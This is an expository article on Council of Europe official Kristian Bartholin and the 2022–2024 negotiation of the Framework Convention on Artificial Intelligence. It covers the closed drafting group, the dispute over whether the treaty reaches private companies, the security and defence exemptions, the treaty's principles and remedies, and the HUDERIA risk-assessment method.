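# Kristian Bartholin and the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI treaty

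## Kristian Bartholin's career and the origins of the AI treaty, up to 2021

Kristian Bartholin is a Danish lawyer at the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation with 46 member states. From 2022 he was secretary to its Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), where governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The member states' foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that sent observers to the preparatory talks.

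A committee secretary's account of a treaty would be useful partly because the secretary has no vote and represents no government. Delegates know their own instructions and whatever other delegates choose to tell them, while the secretary handles every draft and stays on when delegates and chairs change. Much of the written record is also closed to the public. The committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty decided in December 2021 to keep its working groups' material from the general public, and from 2023 states negotiated the text without civil society observers. A secretary's account would also have a weakness, since an official owes the member states discretion and has a professional stake in the treaty's success.

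### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though newcomers often confuse the two. The EU makes law for its 27 members, and its AI Act of 2024 applies directly to companies and public bodies. The Council of Europe includes those 27 states and 19 others, among them the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine, but it cannot make law for them. It works mainly through treaties, which each state is free to join or refuse. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg enforces. The organisation's governing body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers or, for most business, their deputies in Strasbourg. In the AI treaty talks, the EU negotiated for its 27 members, according to a speech in the Council of Europe's *AI Policy Summit 2024* (2024).

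A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general duties and lets each state choose how to meet them. Adoption fixes the treaty's wording but does not bind any state. By signing, a state declares that it intends to join. The AI treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Ratification is the formal consent that makes a state a party, often after a vote in its parliament, and a party must comply once the treaty is in force. States can take years to ratify after signing. The speaking notes in the Council of Europe's *Exchange with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* include thanks to the nine states and the EU that signed first, and a call for the other negotiating states to sign and ratify as quickly as possible.

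### From the Danish immigration service to the AI secretariat

*Kristian Bartholin*, an undated profile by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for its meeting of digital ministers, gives the fullest account of Bartholin's career. He took a master's degree in law at the University of Copenhagen in 1996 and joined the Danish Immigration Service in 1997 as a head of section in its asylum and international departments. From 2000 to 2003 he held the same rank in the international divisions of the interior ministry and then of the ministry for refugees, immigration and integration. Denmark then seconded him to the European Commission, the EU's executive, as a national expert until 2007.

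Bartholin moved to Strasbourg that year and worked first in the secretariat of the Committee for the Prevention of Torture, whose members inspect prisons and other places of detention. From 2008 to 2012 he was in the Criminal Law Division and served as co-secretary to the European Committee on Crime Problems. His longest posting, from 2012 to 2020, was as deputy head of the Counter-Terrorism Division and co-secretary to the Committee on Counter-Terrorism. The next entry in the profile is from 2022, when he became head of the Digital Development Unit and secretary of the CAI.

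The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) did the preparatory work for the treaty from 2019 to 2021. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2021) for CAHAI's last plenary, held from 30 November to 2 December 2021, names Bartholin as "Secretary of CAHAI" and Louise Riondel as co-secretary. A profile published by I4ADA, an institute concerned with accountability in the digital age, names Clementina Barbaro as co-secretary when CAHAI was new. Bartholin's counter-terrorism post ended in 2020, so he could have joined at almost any point in the committee's second half. He was certainly in place when it settled its final recommendations, and he continued to work on the treaty during the negotiations that followed.

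Before CAHAI, Bartholin spent about twelve years as co-secretary to committees in which European governments work out common positions on crime and terrorism, matters where states guard their sovereignty closely. None of his earlier work concerned technology, but the committee experience was probably more relevant training for the job than a background in technology would have been.

### What a secretary can decide

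The same participants' list names Astrid Sønderby Nathan, a Danish justice ministry official, as Denmark's delegate. Bartholin is also Danish, but as a secretary he is listed near the end, among the staff. The secretariat prepares a committee's meetings, drafts and minutes. The committee elects one of the delegates as chair to run the meetings and look for compromises, and the states make the decisions.

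The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021), which records the same plenary, shows this division of labour item by item. The committee examined and amended its final document, adopted it unanimously and instructed the secretariat to send it to the Committee of Ministers. The secretariat explained the next procedural steps, proposed how to preserve the committee's papers and wrote the meeting report.

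This leaves a secretary more influence than the formal position suggests, because someone has to draft the text that states negotiate. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) reproduces a negotiating draft that mixes provisions states had provisionally agreed with new proposals the chair had drafted "with the assistance of the Secretariat". The draft doesn't show how much of the drafting was done by the chair and how much by Bartholin or a colleague. Text under the secretariat's name also can't be taken as Bartholin's own opinion. The chair was the public face of the work. Gregor Strojin, an adviser to the president of Slovenia's supreme court, chaired CAHAI, and Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, later chaired the CAI.

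### Two panels in Venice

There are few records of Bartholin's public appearances. The Privacy Symposium, a data protection conference in Venice, has a speaker page, *Kristian Bartholin*, that lists two sessions, both at the conference.

The first was a 45-minute session on the afternoon of 13 June 2024, under the theme "AI and Compliance", less than four weeks after the ministers had adopted the Convention. The speakers were to present the AI rules being developed at the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the OECD, and the session description mentioned a growing need for a cohesive global framework. That year's symposium ran from 10 to 14 June at Ca' Foscari University, with more than 300 experts, according to the law firm Cooley (2024), one of its sponsors.

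The panel on 15 May 2025 was on "Generative AI, Law Enforcement and National Security". The advance notice, *Privacy Symposium Conference* (2025), lists Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, as chair, and Bartholin as a speaker alongside representatives of the police organisations Europol and INTERPOL and two speakers from OpenAI. The programme entry, the Privacy Symposium's *Generative AI, Law Enforcement and National Security* (2025), lists four questions for the panel, including how security agencies could use advanced AI without compromising privacy and human rights, how AI companies deal with governments that want access to their systems and data, and why some policymakers, in Italy for instance, wanted the data behind AI systems to stay within national borders. Bartholin had worked in counter-terrorism for eight years, so at least the first of these questions would have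 been familiar to him.

These are programme listings, which are weaker evidence than reports of what a speaker said. The Council of Europe's *Participation at the Venice Privacy Symposium 2025* (2025) credits Hanne Juncher, its Director of Security, Integrity and Rule of Law, with making the case for AI regulation and for the Convention that week. The OECD profile lists no session. No published remark by Bartholin on why a treaty was needed has been found, so the reasons must be drawn from colleagues and the committee's papers.

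One of those colleagues was Jan Kleijssen, the director for information society. In Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*, he said that AI had long been a theoretical possibility but was now in practical use, and that its use by governments "really poses challenges to human rights". Marija Pejčinović Burić, Secretary General when the ministers adopted the Convention, said in a statement that CAIDP reproduced that the treaty answered a need for a legal standard "supported by states in different continents". Kleijssen's concern could in principle have led to a purely European instrument, but the standard she described needed support from outside Europe.

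### CAHAI and the case for a treaty, 2019–2021

The process formally began on 11 September 2019, when the ministers' deputies approved CAHAI's terms of reference. The committee was to complete a feasibility study and produce the "potential elements" of a legal framework for the design, development and application of AI, after broad consultation (Council of Europe, 2020). The mandate did not require the framework to be a treaty. According to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes Ad Hoc Committee on AI*, the committee also had to consider existing international legal instruments and the work of other organisations, so it could still have concluded that existing law was enough.

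Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) describes an online plenary in July 2020 with all 47 states then in the Council of Europe, including Russia, which left in 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Israel and the Holy See took part as observers, along with experts from civil society, universities and business.

CAHAI adopted the feasibility study at its third plenary, held on 15–17 December 2020 with more than 200 people online (Council of Europe, *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*, 2020). States that have ratified the European Convention on Human Rights have "positive obligations", meaning they must protect people's rights from other threats as well as refrain from violating those rights themselves. The study's October draft, published by the Council of Europe, presents adapting the law to new technology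 as a response to these obligations, so that people keep effective protection as technology changes. The November draft, also from the Council of Europe, added that legal responses had followed innovation in medicines, biomedicine and cars, and that a response to AI could steer the technology as well as restrain it.

Neither step alone establishes the need for a new treaty. A government could meet a positive obligation through national law, and much of the regulation of cars and medicines is national or, in Europe, EU law. The argument also depends on a finding that existing rules fall short, which the study provided. According to Peets, Hansen and colleagues, lawyers at Covington and Burling, its main conclusion was that current regulation did not create the legal certainty, trust and level playing field needed to guide AI's development. Of these, national law cannot easily provide a level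 playing field between countries.

The study then considered three options for the legal form, which Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* describes. States could add a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, creating new rights or adapting old ones for AI. They could modernise existing treaties, such as the Budapest Convention on cybercrime or Convention 108+ on data protection. Or they could write a new binding instrument. An existing court could have enforced a protocol, but states outside the Council of Europe cannot join the human rights convention, which would have excluded the United States, Canada and Japan. Updating a cybercrime or data protection treaty would have limited the AI rules to those subjects. The study favoured a new framework combining binding and non-binding instruments, but left open how much would go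 into each.

The public could respond to an online survey from 30 March to 29 April 2021. *AI policy, message delivered*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), interpreted the results as clear support for a binding instrument. Among possible follow-up measures, 87% of respondents favoured a centre of expertise on AI and human rights, and 80% favoured helping states ratify and apply Council of Europe treaties. ECNL was not a neutral observer, since it represented the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs in CAHAI and had circulated a guide with model answers during the survey (ECNL, 2021).

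Others in civil society objected to the questionnaire. Global Partners Digital (2021) complained that many of the most important questions only let people rank options or agree or disagree with broad statements, with no room to explain. These included the questions on which themes to prioritize and which elements the legal instrument should include, where one would expect a company, a ministry and a rights group to disagree. High percentages from such a survey, answered by people who chose to take part, show that few respondents opposed a treaty in principle, but they are a poor guide to what respondents wanted it to contain.

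The political decision came before the analysis of the consultation. The foreign ministers met in Hamburg on 21 May 2021. According to a Council of Europe meeting record, Strojin told the committee afterwards that, while keeping an open mind, it was now working towards a "transversal legally binding instrument", meaning one treaty with broad principles for all sectors. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) is dated 17 June, almost four weeks after the ministers met. The secretariat had prepared it with a scientific expert, Marc-Antoine Dilhac. Andrey Neznamov of Russia, who led the consultation group, presented it to the fifth plenary in July.

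That July meeting also gave an early sign of how general the treaty would be. According to the Council of Europe's French-language report, the delegations that spoke about the use of AI in public administration preferred a broad, less detailed approach, with the details left to later instruments for particular sectors. This was convenient for governments because it postponed the most specific duties on their own offices to instruments that nobody had yet undertaken to write.

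CAHAI finished its work at its plenary of 30 November to 2 December 2021. The participants' list names Bartholin as secretary. It also names representatives of IBM and Telefónica, but the entries for Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft are blank. The United States sent two officials from the White House science office. After a keynote by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, the delegates spent most of the three days on a paper called "Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence". The Council of Europe's *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting* describes the paper as an outline of what binding or non-binding instruments could include. The paper was advice to the ministers and not yet a draft treaty.

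The vote was unanimous, though Russia attached a statement. Chapters XII and XIII of the paper raised the possibility of an additional instrument on AI in the public sector, and Russia saw no evident need for one because the general treaty was already meant to cover the public sector. Civil society groups, which had no vote, responded a day later. ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021) said the paper fell "far short of what is needed" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In its last instructions, the committee told its secretariat to send the paper to the Committee of Ministers and pass the working groups' unpublished material to the CAI, which would start negotiating in 2022 with Bartholin as its secretary.

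## The negotiations of 2022 to March 2024: closed drafting and the dispute over scope

The CAI held its first plenary in April 2022, chaired by Thomas Schneider. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which followed the talks as an observer for business, reported in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) that by the second plenary, in September, the committee had a first full text, the "zero draft", and a deadline of November 2023.

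The schedule soon slipped. Global Partners Digital (2022) reported that the European Commission unexpectedly announced at the September plenary that it needed more time. The Commission could not negotiate for the EU's member states until they authorised it, and EU legislators were still considering the AI Act, which would determine how much it could accept in Strasbourg. Hoxtell (2025) concluded in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had a mandate in November 2022. Hoxtell based this on seven interviews, two of them with members of the bureau that steered the committee's work. Eight civil society organisations protested the delay in a joint statement, which CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* summarises. Serious negotiation started only in spring 2023, and the committee finished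 in March 2024, four months late.

The wait also affected what the EU wanted. In early 2023 its diplomatic service, the EEAS, said the goal was a flexible framework convention consistent with the AI Act. Flexibility was a safe goal while the AI Act was unfinished, since a very specific treaty rule might later have conflicted with it.

### Depth against breadth

The negotiating states accepted that the treaty would be binding, but disagreed about what they would give up to get many states to join. Hoxtell calls this a choice between depth (how precise and prescriptive the duties are) and breadth (how many states find the treaty acceptable).

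Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU members put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text, and so did the Commission. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU either way. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also wanted general principles, but for domestic reasons. Congress had passed no general AI law, the Biden administration could act only within existing powers, and its negotiators did not want to commit the country to rules that its legislators were still debating. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the negotiators did want a treaty, partly to establish a common position among democracies on how governments should use AI, which would set them apart from China.

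That left civil society groups as the main advocates of a stricter treaty. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, the digital rights organisation Access Now and ECNL pressed for enforceable rights, independent oversight and bans on some uses of AI.

Three people who took part in the negotiations explained the compromise in June 2024 at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) is an automatic transcript of the discussion and contains errors. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, said he had wanted something more ambitious, such as a specific bill of rights for AI. He said some governments refused to accept detailed international rules before they had national ones, so general principles were the only way to keep them involved. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, saw Canada's job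 as keeping the text usable for as many states as possible. He compared a framework treaty to a duty to have a cat that catches mice, whatever the cat's colour.

Schneider, who moderated, recalled "hard fights" over whether the convention should be European or global in reach. He also recalled criticism in the media for being too accommodating to countries outside Europe. He said he "was convinced, and so was the Secretariat," that the treaty should aim for global reach, because most AI systems come from outside the EU or outside Europe altogether.

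Schneider's remark is the nearest thing on record to Bartholin's own position. The transcript contains no contribution from Bartholin, although Hernández Ramos and Fairchild both thanked a "Christian", almost certainly Bartholin, whom Fairchild could see from the stage. There is also no known public remark by Bartholin on the treaty's scope, the closed drafting or the place of civil society in the talks. Schneider was speaking for the whole secretariat, but the remark is still informative because a secretariat is supposed to serve all delegations alike, and the chair openly described this one as having taken a side on the main strategic question.

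### The drafting group

The Council of Europe recorded a new drafting group in the official decisions of the September 2022 plenary. The group was "composed of potential Parties" to the treaty and would report to the plenary. Only states and the EU could become parties, so civil society groups, companies and academics would see the text only when the group sent it back to the plenary.

How the committee reached this decision is in dispute. According to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), the United States made the proposal in September, and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour, but the committee never formally approved it by consensus. The minutes nevertheless presented the motion "as if it had been approved". In January 2023 the Brussels news site Euractiv gave a similar account, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on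 artificial intelligence*, and added that the United States had wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the United States had pressured the secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature.

The allegation about the minutes is fairly well supported, because ICC made it under its own name, though ICC was also among those shut out. The allegation of American pressure depends on the anonymous sources alone. The official papers count against both allegations. In the list of decisions and a later bureau report, the Council of Europe describes the group as something the committee had agreed to in September. But these papers come from the accused body, so they cannot settle whether it recorded the meeting accurately. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September session is dated 13 January 2023, the last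 day of the next plenary, at which the committee adopted it with amendments. Delegates therefore had a chance to correct the minutes after they had received the complaint.

None of these accounts names Bartholin. No public source shows who in the secretariat wrote the passage or on whose instructions, and no reply from Bartholin is known.

Schneider answered for the committee at that January plenary. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) describes a letter to the chair from AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and CINGO, the conference of international NGOs, which was represented by ECNL. They asked to join the drafting group or, failing that, to sit in silently. Four member states supported closer observation. ICC saw Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic and thought for a while that the committee might reverse itself. Then the United Kingdom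 and the EU suggested keeping the decision, and the other delegations agreed, which made it clearly the committee's own choice, whatever had happened in September.

According to Hoxtell's interviews, the Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way after some EU member states sided with the UK and the US. Officials defended closed meetings as faster and more candid, and complained that leaks of national positions had complicated the talks.

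Schneider told the plenary that involving outsiders in a treaty did not mean opening every discussion to them, and pointed to the part they had played in CAHAI. He promised that there would be a plenary before and after each drafting meeting. Within days of a meeting, observers would receive the proposed text and the reasons for the changes, and they could send comments and suggest their own wording.

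Observers had a substantial formal role, but Hoxtell found that the confidentiality of the drafts kept them from consulting their own members and the timetable left them little time to comment. NGO representatives often repeated written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure that delegates had noticed them. Observers could also respond only to the text that emerged from the closed drafting sessions, without hearing the arguments behind it. However, a government participant told Hoxtell that civil society had influenced the treaty and especially its explanatory report, the official commentary published with it.

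The excluded groups continued to publish their demands. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), dated 28 January, asked negotiators to treat CAHAI's final paper as the baseline for the new text, although civil society had criticised that paper a little over a year earlier. In July, ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) called for a broad scope, with no blanket exemptions for defence or national security.

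### Who has to follow the rules: the scope clause from draft to draft

The hardest argument was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. According to ICC, the zero draft of September 2022 covered both public and private uses of AI. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for government use, including use by contractors working for public agencies, over whom the administration already had legal authority.

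Negotiators discussed two ways of handling the disagreement. With an opt-out, which the EU wanted, the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted itself. With an opt-in, which the United States wanted, it would cover them only if a state chose to include them. One difference is that opting out of a human rights treaty could embarrass a government because it would have to do so publicly, whereas a government that didn't want to opt in could simply do nothing.

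Euractiv reported in June 2023 that the United States had proposed an opt-in clause at a plenary in Strasbourg. The clause would let a party declare, when signing, ratifying or at any later time, how far the treaty would apply beyond AI systems designed, developed or used by the state or on its behalf. Euractiv wrote that the secretariat had so far "indulged the idea" to get as many countries as possible into the treaty. One anonymous source suggested that the Council of Europe also hoped for American money for outreach work. There is no known response to this from Bartholin or the organisation, and nothing else supports the claim about money. The claim that the secretariat wanted wide membership fits what Schneider later said openly about its aims, and that wish would be enough to explain why it tolerated the American clause.

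The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the July text that the secretariat had helped Schneider to prepare, did not reflect that tolerance and contained no opt-in, even if the secretariat favoured one. Its scope clause, then Article 4, applied to the design, development, use and decommissioning of any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and did not distinguish between public bodies and companies. An asterisk marked the clause as the chair's proposal, which the committee had not yet discussed.

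By December the disagreement was visible on the page. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December moved scope to Article 3 and gave three options:

- Option A kept the July approach, with one rule for everyone.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. For private bodies, each party would only take "appropriate steps" towards realising it.
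- Option C had a single scope for both, but moved the difference to a later chapter on implementation. A party would take all appropriate measures, including legislation, for the public sector, and would address the risks from private bodies "progressively".

The draft does not name the states behind each option, so readers outside the drafting group could see that governments disagreed but could not tell which ones to lobby.

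The committee failed to settle the treaty's scope at its January 2024 plenary. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). That same week SIIA (2024), an American software industry association, published a letter urging Secretary of State Antony Blinken to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty and not to hand regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that business representatives were relaxed, having realised early on that the treaty would put few direct duties on companies. The letter suggests that at least part of the American industry was less sure.

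Some members of the House of Representatives disagreed with the industry. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, they cited the Euractiv report on the exclusion of NGOs and urged the administration to have its delegation support provisions that matched its own domestic priorities. They also quoted the administration's statement that voluntary commitments by AI companies were "only a first step".

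Campaigners wanted the opposite of what SIIA sought. An open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* called on the EU and the negotiating states to make the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally. Its signatories included AlgorithmWatch and CAIDP. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that the United States still wanted companies left out when the last round opened in March, and that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported it.

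The agreed text is closest to Option B. Under Article 3 of the adopted treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), a party must apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The treaty therefore covers face recognition that a supplier runs for a police force. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

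Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in. Its supporters did get their way, but the clause is stricter than the American proposal of June 2023, under which a state that did not opt in would have had no obligations regarding its companies. Every party now has some duty regarding the private sector and must state publicly how it will carry it out, a requirement the Commission had argued for. The weakness is that the article does not define "other appropriate measures". At EuroDIG, Wolfgang Benedek, a law professor at Graz, asked whether states could simply rely on companies to regulate themselves, and what a binding treaty would then add. Fairchild replied that half a loaf was better than none. Hernández Ramos said one had to trust that countries such as Canada, the United States and Israel wanted to regulate. Neither said that the text ruled out self-regulation.

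### National security, defence and research

The two sides reversed positions on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover and the EU did not. According to Hoxtell, US officials reasoned that if it were covered, a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on how its security services used AI. The EU's member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The Americans eventually accepted that the Europeans could not change their position. The treaty therefore contains an exemption for companies, obtained by the United States, and one for security services, obtained by the EU, the areas in which domestic politics left the two strongest delegations the least room to compromise.

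The security exemption grew over successive drafts. In July 2023 the scope clause contained no such exemption. The draft allowed limits on the treaty's principles only where a party's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them, with national security as one of several grounds. By December there were four competing versions. The strictest let a party restrict the treaty only where this was necessary to protect "essential" security interests. The loosest preserved a party's freedom to take whatever measures it "determines are necessary", which would have let each government decide for itself what was necessary, subject to its obligations under international law.

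In the final text, a party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts this wording as a success for civil society, but it is a modest one compared with the December drafts. Three of the four versions under consideration then limited the exemption to "essential" interests and applied it only if the activity complied with international law. The adopted clause drops "essential" and turns the condition into an understanding. Human rights law still binds security services, but it is harder to argue that a breach would bring the activity back under the Convention.

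The December draft contained a proposal to exclude AI used for national defence without conditions, and the final article also places defence matters outside the treaty. The exclusion is complete, whereas a party may choose to apply the treaty to its security services.

The July draft exempted research and development unless someone tested or used the system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The final article keeps this approach but limits the exemption to systems "not yet made available for use". A laboratory can therefore develop a model without the treaty applying, but testing it on real benefit claimants or further developing a product already on the market could bring the work within the treaty's scope. Most governments had resisted stricter rules on early research for fear of holding back innovation.

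### What the wide membership cost

Both campaigners and European institutions criticised the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that such general and largely declaratory provisions would lead states to apply the treaty in different ways. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, warmly welcomed the finished draft in April but recalled that it had always wanted private actors within the scope. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quotes the Assembly's regret that the draft did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives the treaty's aim as ensuring that activities "by both public and private actors" comply with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 3 makes the detailed obligations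 compulsory only for the public side.

Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the level of protection had fallen as the talks went on. The changes to Article 3 support this finding. But the states that weakened the text had said they would not sign a stronger one, so the changes don't show that the negotiators could have agreed on a stronger treaty.

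Schneider gave the best argument for accepting their terms, which is that most AI systems are developed outside Europe. A purely European treaty would have added little for the 27 EU states, which were getting the AI Act anyway, and nothing for the countries where the largest developers are based. The main drawback is that those systems are developed largely by companies, and bringing in their home countries meant letting each country decide how far its companies would have to follow the treaty's rules. The only certain gain from including more countries was a common set of duties for governments and their contractors in the states that ratified.

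Fairchild expected later protocols to improve on the text. A party can also amend its declaration, without waiting for a protocol, to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. But the article does not restrict the direction of the change, so a later government could use the same procedure to return to "other appropriate measures".

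## The treaty adopted in May 2024: principles, remedies, risk assessment and the EU AI Act

The Convention puts its duties on states and does not give individuals specific rights. Most articles require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" for a particular purpose, so a state whose laws already achieve that purpose can leave them unchanged. Under Article 1, the measures should vary with the severity and likelihood of the harm.

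The first two obligations in the text published by the Council of Europe are general. Article 4 requires parties to take measures to keep the development and use of AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations. Article 5 requires them to try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice, and to try to protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form opinions freely. According to the explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes, the drafters wanted to help states apply existing human rights to the problems that AI raises, rather than create new rights.

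### The seven principles

The principles in Chapter III are short, and some commit a state to much more than others. Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The explanatory report interprets this to mean that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points". Hernández Ramos, a constitutional lawyer, called it the fundamental principle of the treaty at the 2024 EuroDIG session, because it means treating each person as an individual and not as part of a group or profile. CAHAI's feasibility study had gone further, proposing that people should in principle be able to refuse to interact with an AI system or be subject to its decisions where this could significantly affect their lives. Stoyanova points out that the explanatory report does not mention such a right.

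Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content. The explanatory report adds that transparency includes explainability, meaning that people should be able to get an understandable account of why a system produced a particular result, as far as is technically feasible. It suggests, for example, listing the factors a system uses. Article 9 requires measures to ensure accountability for the harm AI does to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a state may have to adapt its liability law. Article 11 protects privacy and personal data, largely by reference to the data protection law that already binds each party.

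Article 10, on equality, requires each party to take measures aimed at making AI activities respect existing discrimination law. Parties must also take measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", which the explanatory report connects with structural and historical disadvantage. This second requirement could matter for AI because a system trained on past decisions can reproduce an old pattern of exclusion without anyone intending it. But the article leaves each state to decide what to do about this.

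The last two principles are weaker. Article 12 requires measures to promote the reliability of AI systems only "as appropriate". Article 13, on safe innovation, calls on states to enable controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision. A government that never set one up would probably not be in breach of the treaty.

### Remedies and procedural safeguards

Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that a party's other international obligations already require them. To make these remedies usable, the party must ensure that relevant information about the system and its use is documented and given to the authorities entitled to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system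 made or substantially informed. They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for anyone whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. Parties must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human.

Stoyanova objects to the word "significantly", which also limits the duty to document. Human rights law requires a remedy for minor interferences as well as serious ones, and the severity affects only how robust the procedure has to be. The Convention does not define the threshold or settle who decides whether a system meets it. The new duties may therefore apply to fewer systems than the remedies article first suggests. This is a greater practical danger than the loss of existing remedies, because Article 21 preserves whatever rights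 people have under other law. The weak duty to notify is probably the more serious problem, since a person who never learns that an AI system was involved has no reason to ask for the documents.

### Assessing risks, and the HUDERIA method

Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessment must continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, the measures must also consider the views of people whose rights may be affected and require testing before first use and after major changes.

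The same article requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention itself prohibits no use of AI, so a government that assessed live face recognition, for example, and decided to allow it would have complied.

Article 16 does not prescribe a method of assessment. The CAI adopted one, called HUDERIA, on 28 November 2024, six months after the ministers adopted the treaty. HUDERIA is not binding, so a party can adapt it or choose another method. To illustrate its steps, suppose an employer wants software that ranks job applicants so that a recruiter interviews only the top twenty. The developer trained the software on past hiring decisions.

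1. The context-based risk analysis, or COBRA, examines how the employer will use the tool, how the developer designed and built it, and the setting in which it will run. The employer would ask whether the past decisions favoured younger people, and whether recruiters ever look below the top twenty. This step also considers whether AI is a suitable solution at all.
2. In the stakeholder engagement process, the employer consults people the tool could affect, such as applicants, recruiters and trade unions. They may know of harms that the developer has missed.
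3. The risk and impact assessment rates each possible harm. According to Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), the criteria are scale, scope, probability and reversibility. One unfair rejection may be reversible, whereas years of filtering out older applicants would affect many people and be hard to undo.
4. The mitigation plan sets out what the employer will do about these harms, including how an applicant can obtain a remedy. The employer repeats the process when the tool or its use changes.

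At EuroDIG's May 2025 session *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, the AI policy adviser Murielle Popa Fabre said that the American standards institute's risk framework, like HUDERIA, starts from the context in which a company will use a system. She saw a sharper contrast between HUDERIA and the voluntary code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Under that code, companies publish information for anyone to look up, whereas HUDERIA is meant to involve the affected people in the assessment itself.

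That also makes it demanding for a small organisation. At the same session Jordi Ascensi Sala, who led Andorra's delegation to the CAI, said small companies and municipalities would need training and shared libraries of knowledge, according to Digital Watch. The Council of Europe was still developing the detailed guidance in 2026. Its *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) records that experts who met in Strasbourg that February discussed the risk factors for the first step. ITU's *Making AI Safe in the Real World* (2026), a programme page from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes HUDERIA as an answer for a health ministry that needs to know what to do "on Monday morning" when it buys an AI triage system. The method gives such a ministry an order of work and a set of questions, but the ministry must still decide for itself how severe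 a risk has to be before it abandons the purchase.

### Why the duties are so general

Bartholin has made no known remark on any of these provisions or on the AI Act, but other participants have explained why the treaty is general. Jasper Finke, who led Germany's delegation and spoke in a personal capacity at the 2025 EuroDIG session, said the main reason was time, because more specific rules take longer to negotiate and the states had only about a year and a half. Finke also saw the treaty as a starting point, with principles that national legislators and the committee would make more specific later.

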